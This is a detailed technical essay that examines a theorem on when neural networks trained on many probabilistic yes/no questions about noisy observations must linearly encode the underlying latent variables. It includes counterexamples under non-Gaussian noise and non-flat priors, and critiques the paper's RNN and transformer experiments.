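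Noise forces a better representation of x* because it changes the task, even though it adds no information about x*. To output the probability that noise has carried the observations across a boundary, a network must encode how far away the boundary is. Without noise, more boundaries can partly compensate by making the regions smaller, but a finite number of them never determines x* exactly.

### What the data processing inequality adds

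So far the argument has barely used information theory. The inversion and the linear equations show that μ is a function of the state. The data processing inequality could not have shown this, since it only limits how much information the state can contain. Vafidis and colleagues use the inequality in their argument about the map f. They argue that if f(X) allowed better reports than X, f would have added information about x*, which the inequality rules out.

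The inequality contributes something of its own once μ is known to be in the state. Since μ is a function of Z, and Z depends on x* only through X,

I(x*; μ) ≤ I(x*; Z) ≤ I(x*; X)

For Gaussian noise of known size, the sample mean is a sufficient statistic, so the two ends of the inequality are equal. The middle term must then equal both, so no information about x* is missing from the state. This argument depends as much on the sufficiency of μ as on the inequality. If μ lost some information, the ends would differ and the state might lose information too.

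The state can therefore be used to compute the best answer to any question about x*, including questions the network wasn't trained on. From the two reports in the example, we can compute the optimal probability that the second coordinate is above zero, which is Φ(0.1/0.1) = 0.841. We can also compute the probability that x* lies inside a given circle, or the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior added later.

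Neither step limits what else the state may contain. The first part of the theorem allows any readout g, so it also covers a network that merely copies its transformed observations and does all the inference in the readout.

The form of the information can matter a great deal in practice. Meng and colleagues applied reversible changes of coordinates to their networks' representations and measured how well new readouts worked. The score was 0.41 when all images shared one change, but fell to 0.015 when different images got different changes, even though each change was reversible. Undoing the changes brought the score back to 0.41. The full-rank theorem excludes this kind of scrambling. A single readout g has to work on every trial, so applying g and then the formula gives a single function that recovers μ on every trial, though that function may be very complicated.

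The theorem is stronger when the readout is restricted. If the readout is only a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, the inputs to the sigmoid must be linear functions of the hidden state. A raw copy of the transformed observations usually does not meet this requirement.

### How linear is the estimate?

The claim about linear recovery starts from this kind of readout. The recovery formula multiplies Z by a matrix with one column per question, so Z must have exactly one entry per question. These entries are the inputs to the sigmoid, known as logits. For a logit L, the report is Ŷ = sigmoid(L) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ). In the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues, the hidden state has 64 units, and a readout matrix converts their activations into logits. Because this conversion is linear, any linear function of the logits is also a linear function of the 64 activations, so the claim also applies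 to the hidden state. This would no longer follow if the readout had a nonlinear layer of its own.

Exact recovery of the distances requires Φ⁻¹(sigmoid(L)). Both Φ and the sigmoid are S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, and stretching one horizontally makes it look very much like the other. Vafidis and colleagues therefore use the approximation

Φ⁻¹(sigmoid(L)) ≈ 0.5886 L

which turns the theorem's formula into a linear one:

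μ ≈ (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ [ 0.5886 (σ/√t) L + b ]

The approximation is accurate for small logits but too high for larger ones. At L = 2, the exact and approximate values are both 1.18. At L = 5, the exact value is 2.47 and the approximate value is 2.94. At L = 10, they are 3.9 and 5.9.

The gap keeps growing because the two curves approach 1 at different rates. *Distributional Consistency Loss* (2025), a paper about reconstructing signals from noisy measurements, derives an approximation to the logit of Φ(z) for large z:

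logit(Φ(z)) ≈ z²/2 + ln z + ln √(2π)

Close to a boundary the logit is proportional to the distance, but far away it grows with the square of the distance, so no single constant of proportionality holds at all distances.

Vafidis and colleagues support their approximation with an average error of 0.0039 for logits between −10 and 10, but this error is the difference in probability between the two curves. At L = 10 both curves are so close to 1 that they differ by less than 0.00005, even though the corresponding distances differ by two posterior standard deviations. A close match in probability is therefore weak evidence that the linear formula recovers μ accurately.

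Whether this matters depends on how many boundaries are many posterior standard deviations from μ. In the paper's experiments σ is 0.2 and t is 20, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.2/√20 ≈ 0.045, while each coordinate of x* ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The table shows what the linear formula gives for exactly optimal reports at these settings.

| True distance from boundary | In posterior standard deviations | Exact logit | Distance from the linear formula |
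|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 18.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 11.2 | 65.8 | 1.73 |

The larger distances are typical. If a boundary runs through the middle of the square, parallel to one side, a random point is more than two posterior standard deviations from it 82 percent of the time. The average distance is 0.25, and at that distance the formula gives almost double the right answer.

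A fitted linear probe would do better, because its constant is fitted to the data. For this central boundary, with μ spread evenly across the square, the best linear map from the exact logit explains about 96 percent of the variance in distance. A linear probe can therefore score highly even when the relationship is clearly curved. Its errors would still be systematic, with true distances of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.50 predicted as about 0.02, 0.17 and 0.61.

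With more questions, the curvature can partly cancel. If μ lies at position x between two parallel boundaries at −a and a, and is far from both, the logits are roughly (x + a)²/2 and −(a − x)²/2, with distances measured in posterior standard deviations. Their sum is 2ax, which is linear in x. For boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 and the paper's noise level, the exact sums at x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are 50.4, 100.8 and 151.3, so the cancellation is nearly complete. A probe that combines logits from boundaries on both sides of μ may therefore recover it much more accurately than the single-boundary case suggests. The theorem's formula does not use this cancellation systematically, because it applies the same constant to every logit and weights the questions by their directions but not their offsets.

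A trained network might not have the exact logits at all. If its logits were instead proportional to the distances, L = k√t/(0.5886σ), its reports would be slightly wrong. But the extra cross-entropy loss would never exceed about 0.003 nats per question, and it would nearly vanish both close to a boundary and very far from it. Training would therefore favor the curved logits only slightly over the straight ones.

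A near-optimal network can therefore make μ linearly recoverable while giving up almost nothing, and perhaps we should expect it to, but optimality doesn't force it to. If anything, requiring exact probabilities works against linear recovery. For example, a network with two questions about two coordinates, whose state consists of its two exact logits, meets every condition of the theorem, but no linear map recovers μ exactly from its state.

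### Networks that are only nearly optimal

Since no trained network outputs exact probabilities, Vafidis and colleagues add a corollary for suboptimal networks. It assumes that each output equals the true posterior probability plus an error, and that the errors have zero mean and equal variance and are independent across questions. It also requires C to be well-conditioned, which excludes boundaries that are nearly all parallel. The least-squares formula then gives an estimate μ̃ whose error should fall roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of questions, N, grows.

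Adding boundaries reduces the error in μ̃ in the same way that averaging more measurements does. If the recovered distances have independent errors of standard deviation δ, and the N boundaries face evenly in all directions, then CᵀC is approximately N/D times the identity matrix, and the error in each coordinate of μ̃ has a standard deviation of δ√(D/N). In two dimensions, this standard deviation is δ with two perpendicular boundaries and 0.29δ with 24 evenly spread ones.

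But the corollary makes its assumptions about the reports, and the averaging works only if they also hold for the distances. Φ⁻¹ converts reports into distances, and it is steep near 0 and 1. Suppose the correct report is 0.977 and the network reports 0.957 or 0.997 with equal probability. The errors in the reports average to zero, but the recovered distances are 1.72 and 2.75 posterior standard deviations, which average to 2.23 instead of 2.0. Asking more questions will not remove this kind of bias, although the biases from boundaries on opposite sides of μ can partly offset each other.

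The assumptions cannot hold for extreme probabilities. If the correct report is 0.9999, an error of +0.01 would produce a "probability" above 1. Errors near the ends of the scale can average to zero only if they are tiny, which would give them a lower variance than errors in the middle. At the paper's noise level, this affects a large share of the reports.

Equal errors in the reports also have very unequal effects on the estimate. An error of 0.001 in a report shifts the recovered distance by 0.0025 posterior standard deviations if μ is on the boundary, but by between 0.2 and 0.4 if μ is three standard deviations away. The least-squares formula in the corollary gives both distances equal weight. Recovering μ from a real network's reports would work better with less weight on the distant boundaries, as statisticians usually give less weight to less precise measurements.

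Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. The network computes all its reports from a single hidden state, so an error in that state affects many of them at once. Suppose that in the worked example, an error in the state makes every report correct for (0.25, 0.1) instead of (0.2, 0.1). The two reports are then 0.994 and 0.903, and the formula returns exactly (0.25, 0.1). Even with a thousand questions, the equations would all agree on that point, so we couldn't detect the error from the reports.

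As this example suggests, applying the corollary's formula to an imperfect network recovers the estimate implied by the network's own reports. Averaging over more questions removes only the errors that the readout introduces separately for each one. How far the implied estimate lies from the true sample mean depends on how well the network has combined its observations, and measuring that distance requires comparing μ̃ with the observations themselves.

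## Other noise and other priors: where the theorem fails

The full-rank theorem turns each report into a distance by inverting Φ, which works because the posterior is the same round Gaussian for every set of observations and only its centre moves. In an appendix, Vafidis and colleagues argue that the proof extends to a much wider class of noise. Their examples include Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, and Student t noise, whose heavy tails produce occasional very large errors. The extension fails for repeated observations. After as few as two observations with Laplace noise, a network can report exactly the right probability even though its state does not determine the posterior mean. A non-flat prior causes a milder problem, which matters because the paper's experiments use one.

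### What the extension needs

The appendix requires that the noise is added to x* and can take any value, and that the posterior can be calculated or at least well approximated. It also requires an invertible distribution function for the posterior along each direction c. Write F(z) for the posterior probability that c · x* exceeds its centre c · μ by at most z. The correct report for a boundary with offset b is then

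Ŷ = 1 − F(b − c · μ)

and solving for the distance k = c · μ − b gives

k = −F⁻¹(1 − Ŷ)

(The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

This inversion requires knowing F. F is the same on every trial if the noise is Gaussian with known size and the number of observations is fixed. With other noise, F usually depends on the observations, and one cannot tell from the report which F produced it. The appendix requires each F to be invertible, but the proof needs a single F for all data sets. A similar problem came up in one dimension when the number of observations varied, because the width of the posterior then varied too.

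In some cases the posterior's shape stays fixed. After a single observation under a flat prior, the posterior is the noise distribution reflected and centred on that observation, so the extension is correct for t = 1. It is also correct for Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, which Vafidis and colleagues handle by replacing σ with √(cᵀΣc), the noise's standard deviation along c, where Σ is the noise's covariance matrix.

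### A counterexample to check by hand

Let x* be a single number with a flat prior, and let the noise be Laplace with scale 1, so its density is ½e^(−|z|). The network receives two observations and must report the probability that x* exceeds 1.

Suppose the observations are −1 and 1. The posterior density at x is proportional to e^(−|x + 1| − |x − 1|). Between −1 and 1, the distances from x to the two observations add up to 2, so the density is flat there. Above 1 it falls as e^(−2x), and below −1 it falls symmetrically. If the flat part has height 1, it has area 2, and each tail has area ½. The total area is 3, so the probability that x* exceeds 1 is ½ ÷ 3 = 1/6. By symmetry, the posterior mean is 0.

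Now suppose that both observations equal 0.451. The density is proportional to e^(−2|x − 0.451|), and the probability above 1 is

½ e^(−2 × 0.549) = 1/6

because 0.549 is half the natural logarithm of 3. The posterior mean is now 0.451, but the correct report has not changed.

The second posterior is narrower and its centre is closer to the threshold, and the two differences cancel. Many other pairs of observations give the same report:

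| Observations | Probability that x* > 1 | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.451 and 0.451 | 1/6 | 0.451 | 0.71 |
| −0.203 and 0.797 | 1/6 | 0.297 | 0.82 |
| −1 and 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1.03 |
| −6 and 2 | 1/6 | −2 | 2.65 |

Pairs that are further apart lower the mean without limit. A network that only has to answer this question can map all of these data sets to the same state and still be exactly optimal. This example meets every condition in the appendix, because the noise is additive and can take any value, and each posterior has a simple formula and an invertible distribution function.

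A second question, whether x* exceeds 0, would separate some of these cases. The probability is 0.5 for the observations −1 and 1, but 0.797 when both are 0.451. With three observations, however, no finite list of thresholds is enough. The data sets (−2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, −1) both add up to zero, so for any x above 2 the three distances from x add up to 3x, and for any x below −2 they add up to −3x. The two unscaled posterior densities are therefore identical outside the interval from −2 to 2. Inside it they are mirror images, so the areas under them are equal. The probability of exceeding b is therefore the same for both data sets whenever b is at least 2 or at most −2.

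The posterior means are still 0.427 and −0.427, and the maximum likelihood estimates, which for Laplace noise are the middle observations, are 1 and −1. Any finite list of thresholds leaves gaps, and we can shrink and shift the two data sets to fit inside one. The reports then agree at every threshold on the list, but the posterior means differ, though only slightly if the gap is narrow.

The appendix also asserts that symmetric, single-peaked noise gives a posterior that is "symmetric and unimodal". The data set (−2, 1, 1) is a counterexample to the symmetry, since its posterior peaks at 1 but has its mean at 0.427. Student t noise can break the other half of the claim. Take t noise with three degrees of freedom and scale 1, and observations of −3 and 3. The posterior density is proportional to

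1 / (x⁴ − 12x² + 144)²

which has two peaks, at about ±2.45, each 1.8 times as high as the dip at zero. Each observation could be the one with the large error, so the posterior favours values near one or the other. Vafidis and colleagues write that the posterior under t noise "is also a multivariate t-distribution", but a t-distribution has only one peak.

### Which noise keeps the shape fixed

If the posterior under a flat prior always has the same shape, its centre is a sufficient statistic, because the centre is enough to reconstruct the posterior. One number then summarises any amount of data about a one-dimensional x*. The classical Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem shows that such summaries are rare. Among families of distributions with common support, exponential families are essentially the only ones with a sufficient statistic whose dimension does not grow with the sample size (*A New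 Look at the Classical Estimation Problem*, 2026).

In an exponential family, the log density is a sum of a fixed number of products, each a function of the parameter times a function of the observation, plus terms that involve only one of the two. Adding up the log densities of many observations therefore requires only a fixed number of running sums. For Gaussian noise of known variance, the only one needed is the sum of the observations. The Laplace log density, −|X − x*|, doesn't split up this way. Each observation puts a kink in the posterior at its own value, and the kink stays there as more observations arrive.

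"Common support" means that the range of possible observations does not depend on the parameter. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys stated the theorem without this condition, and that the uniform distribution is then a counterexample, because the largest observation is a sufficient statistic when only the upper limit is unknown.

In *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem*, Gayen and Kumar (2022) apply the theorem to t distributions with three degrees of freedom and unknown centre and scale. They conclude that no non-trivial sufficient statistic exists and that estimation requires the entire sample. They also find two sums that suffice for a non-standard method of estimation, but these sums do not determine the ordinary likelihood or, therefore, the posterior.

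Ferguson (1962), in *Location and Scale Parameters in Exponential Families of Distributions*, strengthened earlier results by showing that if the single parameter of an exponential family only shifts the distribution, the distribution must be normal or log-gamma (the logarithm of a gamma-distributed variable, possibly rescaled). Together with the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, this implies that for a one-dimensional x*, repeated independent observations and additive noise that satisfies the regularity conditions, the posterior keeps a fixed shape only if the noise is Gaussian or log-gamma.

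Gumbel noise, a lopsided distribution often used to model extreme values, belongs to the log-gamma group. With scale 1 and a flat prior, the posterior density after t observations is proportional to

exp(t x − S eˣ), where S = Σ e^(−Xᵢ)

Changing S only shifts this curve along the axis by ln S. One report therefore determines S, and S determines the posterior mean. The theorem's argument works here with a different distribution function in place of Φ, but the estimate it recovers isn't the sample mean.

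The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem concerns summaries that preserve the entire posterior, and the mean is only one feature of the posterior. The theorem explains why the shape varies under Laplace noise, but it doesn't by itself show that reports fail to determine the mean. Proving that takes an explicit example, such as the one with three observations.

### Asking about every half-space

One repair is to require the network to report the exact posterior probability that c · x* > b for every direction c and every offset b. For each c, these probabilities give the full posterior distribution of x* along c. The Cramér–Wold theorem states that a probability distribution in several dimensions is determined by its projections onto all lines through the origin. The network's state would therefore have to determine the whole posterior, whatever the noise or the prior.

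Recovering only the posterior mean requires fewer questions. If the network reports the probability for every threshold along D independent directions, we can calculate the mean along each direction and solve for the mean of x* as in the original proof.

Knowing a posterior's projections onto a finite set of directions need not determine the rest of it. Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford (2022), in *A Cramér–Wold Theorem for Elliptical Distributions*, cite constructions that, for any finite set of directions, give a Gaussian and a different distribution with identical projections onto those directions. Their theorem covers elliptical distributions, whose density contours are ellipses or their higher-dimensional counterparts. Two elliptical distributions in D dimensions are the same if their projections match on a suitable set of D(D + 1)/2 lines. In two dimensions, any three distinct lines are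 enough. Projections onto D independent lines fix the centre.

This doesn't justify the appendix's claim about elliptical noise. An elliptical distribution is symmetric about its centre, but elliptical noise can produce an asymmetric posterior, as Laplace noise did for the data set (−2, 1, 1). Also, even along a single line, a report gives only one point of the distribution function, whereas Fraiman and colleagues assume that the whole function is known.

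A finite set of thresholds can still determine the mean approximately if x* is bounded. Suppose x* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, as in the paper's experiments. In one dimension,

E[x* | X] = −0.5 + ∫ P(x* > b | X) db

with the integral running from −0.5 to 0.5. The probability can only fall as b rises, so reports at a spacing of 0.1 confine the integral to a range no wider than 0.1. The midpoint of that range is within 0.05 of the posterior mean. Nine thresholds per coordinate, 18 questions in two dimensions, therefore determine each coordinate of the mean to within 0.05 under any noise and any prior on that square. Unlike the original theorem, this argument depends on where the boundaries lie as well as which way they face. (Choices between actions can force the exact mean under any noise if the payoffs are suitable.)

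### A prior that is not flat

The original proof assumes a flat prior over the whole space, but in the experiments each coordinate of x* is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and an optimal network would use that fact.

Suppose the network makes one observation of one coordinate, with σ = 0.2, and it is exactly 0.5. The maximum likelihood estimate is 0.5. The uniform prior rules out everything above 0.5, so the posterior is the lower half of a Gaussian, and its mean is

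0.5 − 0.2 × √(2/π) = 0.34

The prior also changes the correct reports. The probability that x* exceeds 0.3 is 0.841 under a flat prior and 0.683 under the uniform one. Putting 0.683 into the theorem's formula gives 0.395, which matches neither estimate. The correct report for a threshold at 0 gives 0.449, so the formula's answer changes with the threshold when the reports are optimal for the actual prior.

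What the state must contain is a separate matter, and in one dimension the conclusion survives. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, prove an identity that holds for Gaussian noise and any prior. Let U be a quantity that is related to the observations only through x*. For t observations with sample mean X̄, the identity gives

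d E[U | X̄] / dX̄ = (t/σ²) Cov(x*, U | X̄)

where Cov is the posterior covariance. If U is x* itself, the right-hand side is the posterior variance times t/σ². That is positive unless the posterior is a single point, so the posterior mean rises strictly with the sample mean, and each determines the other.

If U is the answer to "is x* above b?", coded as 1 or 0, the left-hand side is the slope of the correct report, p. The covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average of x* above b and its average below b. This is positive as long as the prior allows both answers, so a single exact report still determines the sample mean, and with it the posterior mean. To recover either one, a researcher has to invert a prior-dependent curve instead of Φ.

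In several dimensions, the identity of Dytso and colleagues still implies that the sample mean and the posterior mean determine each other, as long as the prior does not confine x* to a lower-dimensional flat surface, such as a line in the plane. However, the reports may not determine either mean, even if C has full rank.

For example, suppose x* has two coordinates and the prior is uniform over two squares, one where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and one where both lie between −1 and 0. The two questions are whether the first coordinate is positive and whether the second is. Their boundaries are perpendicular, so C has full rank. But under this prior the two answers are always the same, so the network reports the same number for both. By symmetry, sample means of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) give identical reports but different posterior means.

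We therefore need to check the covariance of x* with each yes/no answer. For each question, this is a vector of D covariances that points in the direction in which moving the sample mean raises the report fastest. If these vectors span all D dimensions, every small change in the sample mean changes at least one report. Under a flat prior, each vector points along the corresponding row of C, so it is enough for C to have full rank. Full rank is also enough under a Gaussian prior that allows x* to vary in every direction, where the posterior covariance matrix multiplies each row. In the example with two squares, the two vectors are identical.

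If the vectors span the space for every data set, nearby sample means must give different reports. Showing that distant sample means also give different reports requires a further argument.

### Many observations, and the trained networks

The best defense of the theorem is that these problems shrink as observations accumulate. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose width depends only on the noise distribution and the number of observations, provided the noise distribution is regular enough and the prior density is continuous and positive around the true value. Laplace and t noise are both regular enough. The original proof then holds approximately, with an efficient estimate in place of the sample mean. The prior's influence also fades. With the 20 observations used in the experiments, a sample mean of 0.5 gives a posterior mean of 0.464 instead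 of 0.34, and a sample mean of 0.4 gives 0.3985.

The Gaussian approximation is good in the middle of the posterior but can be poor in its tails, and many of the reports come from the tails. With Laplace noise of standard deviation 0.2, 20 observations and a boundary 0.25 away, it predicts a log density at the boundary about 31 below the peak, whereas the actual drop is typically about 19. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the exact report would give a distance of roughly 0.19 instead of 0.25. The approximate and exact probabilities are both far too small to affect training, so the error matters more for exact recovery from the reports than for what a network would learn.

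The prior's influence fades except near the edges. In two dimensions, about a third of the values of x* lie within two posterior standard deviations of an edge of the square, where the prior still cuts off a noticeable part of the posterior.

Vafidis and colleagues also trained networks under other kinds of noise, with 24 questions about two coordinates. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state to x* on three quadrants of the square and tested it on the fourth. The median test r², the share of the variance in x* that the map explains, was 0.96 both under the standard noise and with the noise doubled in one coordinate. It was 0.95 under Gumbel noise and when each noise value was correlated with the one before (with a coefficient of 0.7).

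These results show that the training method tolerates different noise, but they don't test the failure described here. Under a flat prior, all three kinds of noise give the posterior a fixed shape. The first two are Gaussian, and correlation between successive observations only changes how much weight each should get. Gumbel noise is log-gamma. Vafidis and colleagues chose it because its distribution function does not match a sigmoid, which might have made the estimate harder to recover linearly. But the reports depend on the distribution function of the posterior, which is already close to Gaussian after 20 Gumbel observations. Its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, is then −0.23, compared with −1.14 after one observation. Vafidis and colleagues report no networks trained with Laplace or t noise.

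Even for a network trained with Laplace noise, the r² for x* would be too insensitive to show whether the hidden state encodes the posterior mean or the sample mean. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2 and 20 observations, the sample mean would score 0.976, and the posterior mean, which uses the data more efficiently, about 0.99. A score of 0.95 could come from a slightly imperfect version of either. Training on two or three observations would separate the estimates more clearly, and a researcher could then compare the network's states for data sets that require the same reports but have different posterior means.

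## Networks trained on the yes/no questions

The full-rank theorem is about optimal networks, and training never produces one exactly. Vafidis and colleagues therefore trained networks to answer many yes/no questions at once and used linear probes to look for x* in their hidden states. The probes recovered x* almost as accurately as the noise allows, even in a part of the square not used to fit the probes. Other findings go beyond the theorem, such as the loss of the estimate when there are too few questions.

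### The networks and their training

The first version of the work, *Disentangling Representations in RNNs through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024), covered only recurrent networks, which read one observation at a time and carry their hidden state forward. The 2025 conference version added a one-layer GPT-2, a small transformer.

On each trial, the network receives 20 noisy observations of the two coordinates, with σ = 0.2. Each observation first passes through an encoder, a three-layer network with random weights and 40 outputs. Training doesn't change the encoder, so the network has to undo its scrambling as well as average out the noise.

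The main architecture is a "leaky" recurrent network with 64 units. In general, such a unit loses part of its old activation at each step. Here one step lasts exactly as long as the units' time constant, so the update reduces to

z_new = max(0, W_rec z_old + W_in x_in + bias)

where x_in is the encoder's output. Nothing of the old activation survives except what the recurrent weights W_rec pass on, so training has to build the memory into those weights.

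The network answers 24 yes/no questions about x* at the end of the trial and is trained on the true answers. The first version of the paper used labels of −1 and +1 with squared error. The best output under that loss is 2p − 1, where p is the posterior probability of "yes", so minimizing it requires exact probabilities, as minimizing cross-entropy does.

The trained networks answered about 95 percent of the questions correctly. In a variant of the task, Vafidis and colleagues give a formula for the same 24 lines that has no offset, so every line passes through the centre of the square. If these lines face evenly in all directions, an optimal network would answer only about 96 percent correctly. The networks' accuracy was therefore close to optimal, but the theorem assumes exact probabilities, which accuracy does not measure.

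### What the probe recovered

Vafidis and colleagues trained five networks, held out each of the four quadrants in turn and repeated each fit of the linear map five times, giving 100 tests. The median r² on the held-out quadrant was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they fitted the map on all four quadrants.

Holding out a quadrant makes this a stricter test than an ordinary probe. If the state represented x* in a different format in each quadrant, a linear map might still fit three of them tolerably but would fail on the fourth. The small gap between 0.96 and 0.97 indicates that roughly the same linear code covers the whole square. Ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep) gave similar results, but the LSTMs varied much less from run to run.

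Even crude information about x* gives a high r², so an r² of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks. A state that held only the signs of the two coordinates would allow guesses of ±0.25 and an r² of 0.75. Bare answers to 24 questions whose lines all pass through the centre reveal at most the direction of x* from the centre. Given only the direction, the best guess is two thirds of the way to the edge, which gives an r² of 8/9, or 0.89. The networks scored higher, so they must also have encoded some information about the distance, which an optimal network needs for its probabilities but not for its bare answers.

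### The ceiling on r²

Noise limits how well anyone can recover x*. Vafidis and colleagues derive a theoretical maximum from the definition

r² = 1 − (mean squared error) / Var(x*)

They take the sample mean as the estimate, so the mean squared error in each coordinate is σ²/t = 0.04/t. The variance of a number spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 is 1/12. Dividing one by the other gives

r² = 1 − 0.48/t

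which is 0.976 for 20 observations.

The reported scores are comparable with this ceiling only if Vafidis and colleagues divided the error by the variance over the whole square. They presumably did, since the networks scored 0.96 and 0.97 on single quadrants. The variance within a single quadrant is a quarter as large, so dividing by it would give even the sample mean a score of only 0.904.

On that reading, the networks fall just short of the ceiling. They leave 0.04 of the variance unexplained on the held-out quadrant, compared with 0.024 for the sample mean, so their squared error is about two thirds larger. Their typical error is 0.058, compared with 0.045 for the sample mean.

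However, the formula does not give a true maximum, because it ignores the prior, and the posterior mean has a smaller error. Even a linear probe that uses only the sample mean can do better than the formula, because fitting the probe shrinks the estimate toward zero. The best multiplier is 1/(1 + 0.48/t), which is also the resulting r².

| Observations | Stated ceiling (sample mean) | Sample mean, rescaled by a probe | Posterior mean under the true prior |
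|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.676 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.920 |
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

After 20 observations the three values are almost equal, but the choice of formula matters much more early in a trial. Vafidis and colleagues compare their ceiling with networks that have to respond at every time step, and find that the highest r² is close to the ceiling or just below it. After one observation, an optimal network's r² should be well above the ceiling.

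Those networks had a different task. For a line with slope parameter α, the target at each step was the running sum of X₁ − αX₂, rounded to a whole number and frozen once it reached +5 or −5. Before any sum freezes, two sums with different α determine the sample mean up to rounding. The targets therefore contain the estimate, which explains why these networks did better than the original ones when there were few questions.

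### Too few questions, too little noise

Vafidis and colleagues chose boundaries at random to vary the number of dimensions D, and trained networks with different numbers of questions N. Recovery was poor when N was less than D and improved once N reached D, abruptly for small D and gradually for larger D.

The theorem does not predict the poor results when N < D, because a network trained on too few questions could answer them optimally and still keep a full estimate of x*. Training seems to have made these networks discard information the questions did not require. Random boundaries almost always give C full rank as soon as N = D, but a square matrix with random rows is often close to rank-deficient, more so as D grows. This magnifies the network's errors, which explains why the results improve only gradually in higher dimensions.

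The amount of noise also mattered, although under the theorem any noise above zero is enough for an exactly optimal network. Vafidis and colleagues trained networks with more noise but tested them all at σ = 0.2. More noise in training consistently improved recovery on the held-out quadrant, although accuracy during training fell to the low 90s. With enough noise, networks trained on three questions did as well as networks trained on 12 questions with less noise.

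The likely reason is that more noise gives a larger share of trials correct reports visibly different from 0 and 1, and the network learns about distance from those trials. When σ doubles to 0.4, the share of points more than two posterior standard deviations from a central vertical line, where correct reports are close to 0 or 1, falls from 82 to 64 percent.

The position of the boundaries had a similar effect. In one experiment, all 24 lines ran through the first and third quadrants. Their directions still spanned the plane, so the theorem's condition held, but the median r² on held-out quadrants fell to 0.80. Results were worst in the second and fourth quadrants, which no line crossed. The point (−0.25, 0.25) is at least 5.6 posterior standard deviations from every such line, so the correct reports there differ from 0 or 1 by at most about one part in 100 million. The exact reports still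 determine the sample mean, but the loss barely penalizes errors in such small differences.

Surprisingly, recovery across the whole square stayed good with correlations of up to 0.97 between the two coordinates during training. It dropped sharply at a correlation of 1. In that case x* always lies on a line, so a network can ignore the other direction without doing worse in training.

Vafidis and colleagues also tried questions with curved boundaries of the form x₁x₂ = γ, which the theorem does not cover. The median r² on the held-out quadrant was 0.71. It rose to 0.94 when they alternated batches of these questions with batches of the linear ones.

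### A sheet of stable states

The recurrent networks have to keep their estimate while more observations arrive. To see how, Vafidis and colleagues switched off the input, kept the weights fixed and searched for hidden states that the network's dynamics leave unchanged. These stable states formed a two-dimensional sheet, with one direction for each coordinate of x*. During a trial, the hidden state starts near the middle of the sheet and moves outward to the position that corresponds to x*. When the researchers added a 500-millisecond delay before the answer, the state drifted only slightly.

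The sheet is better evidence about mechanism than the probe results alone because it shows how the network can store a continuous range of estimates. It does not show that the answers change when the state moves along the probe's directions. A direct test would be to shift the state along the sheet and check whether all 24 answers change as they should.

Networks trained without noise did not form the sheet. Vafidis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of pressure to represent distances from the boundaries. But removing the noise also removes the need for memory, because each of the 20 observations then reveals x* exactly and the last one is enough. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Presenting a single noisy observation, followed by the usual questions, could separate them because it requires graded probabilities but no averaging.

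### Why the directions might be perpendicular

In their slides, Vafidis and colleagues call a representation disentangled if it encodes the hidden factors in perpendicular directions, and abstract if a linear map can also recover them. Neither definition requires separate neurons for separate factors. In the recurrent networks, only about 10 percent of the units were active at any time, and every active unit responded to both coordinates.

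The orthogonality corollary is about the directions that the linear recovery formula uses. Let A = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ. Each row of A contains the weights that extract one coordinate of the estimate from the logits, up to a common factor. The inner products between these rows are the entries of

AAᵀ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ C(CᵀC)⁻¹ = (CᵀC)⁻¹

so the rows are perpendicular exactly when CᵀC is diagonal. For many random boundaries CᵀC is close to N/D times the identity matrix, which is diagonal.

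With the two boundaries from the earlier worked example, c = (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the off-diagonal entry of CᵀC is 0.48 and the angle between the rows of A is 121 degrees. With 24 random boundaries in the plane, the angle is typically within about 8 degrees of 90. Two perpendicular boundaries already give exactly 90 degrees, so a large number of questions is not essential.

Vafidis and colleagues measured the angles between the fitted probes for different coordinates. In recurrent networks, the angles approached 90 degrees when N was much larger than D, as the corollary suggests. In transformers, the angles approached 90 degrees as soon as N reached D, which Vafidis and colleagues say is earlier than their theory guarantees.

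The comparison is loose because the corollary is about directions among the logits, while the probes read the hidden units. Optimal outputs do not fix the angles between directions in the hidden state. Suppose two hidden units store μ₁ and μ₁ + μ₂, and the questions concern μ₁ and μ₂ separately. The readout can recover μ₂ by subtracting the first unit from the second, so the logits are the same as if the units had stored μ₁ and μ₂. But the weights that extract the two coordinates are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart instead of 90.

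The right angles are therefore a finding about what training produces. The transformer result needs another explanation, because with only D random boundaries the corollary's formula usually gives angles far from 90 degrees. Chance could explain part of it, since two unrelated directions in a 64-dimensional space are typically within about 7 degrees of perpendicular. Angles near 90 degrees therefore mean little without a comparison to random directions.

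### One question at a time

If a network forms the estimate because it must answer several questions at once, the estimate should disappear when the network has to answer only one. Vafidis and colleagues tested this with two questions, whether x₁ > x₂ and whether x₁ + x₂ > 0. An extra input indicated which question the network had to answer on each trial. They also left out the random encoder, which made the task easier.

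These networks formed two separate lines of stable states, one for each question, in different parts of the state space, rather than a two-dimensional sheet. One line presumably tracks the difference between the coordinates and the other their sum. Vafidis and colleagues report that the two-dimensional x* "cannot be decoded from network activity", though they give no r² for this case.

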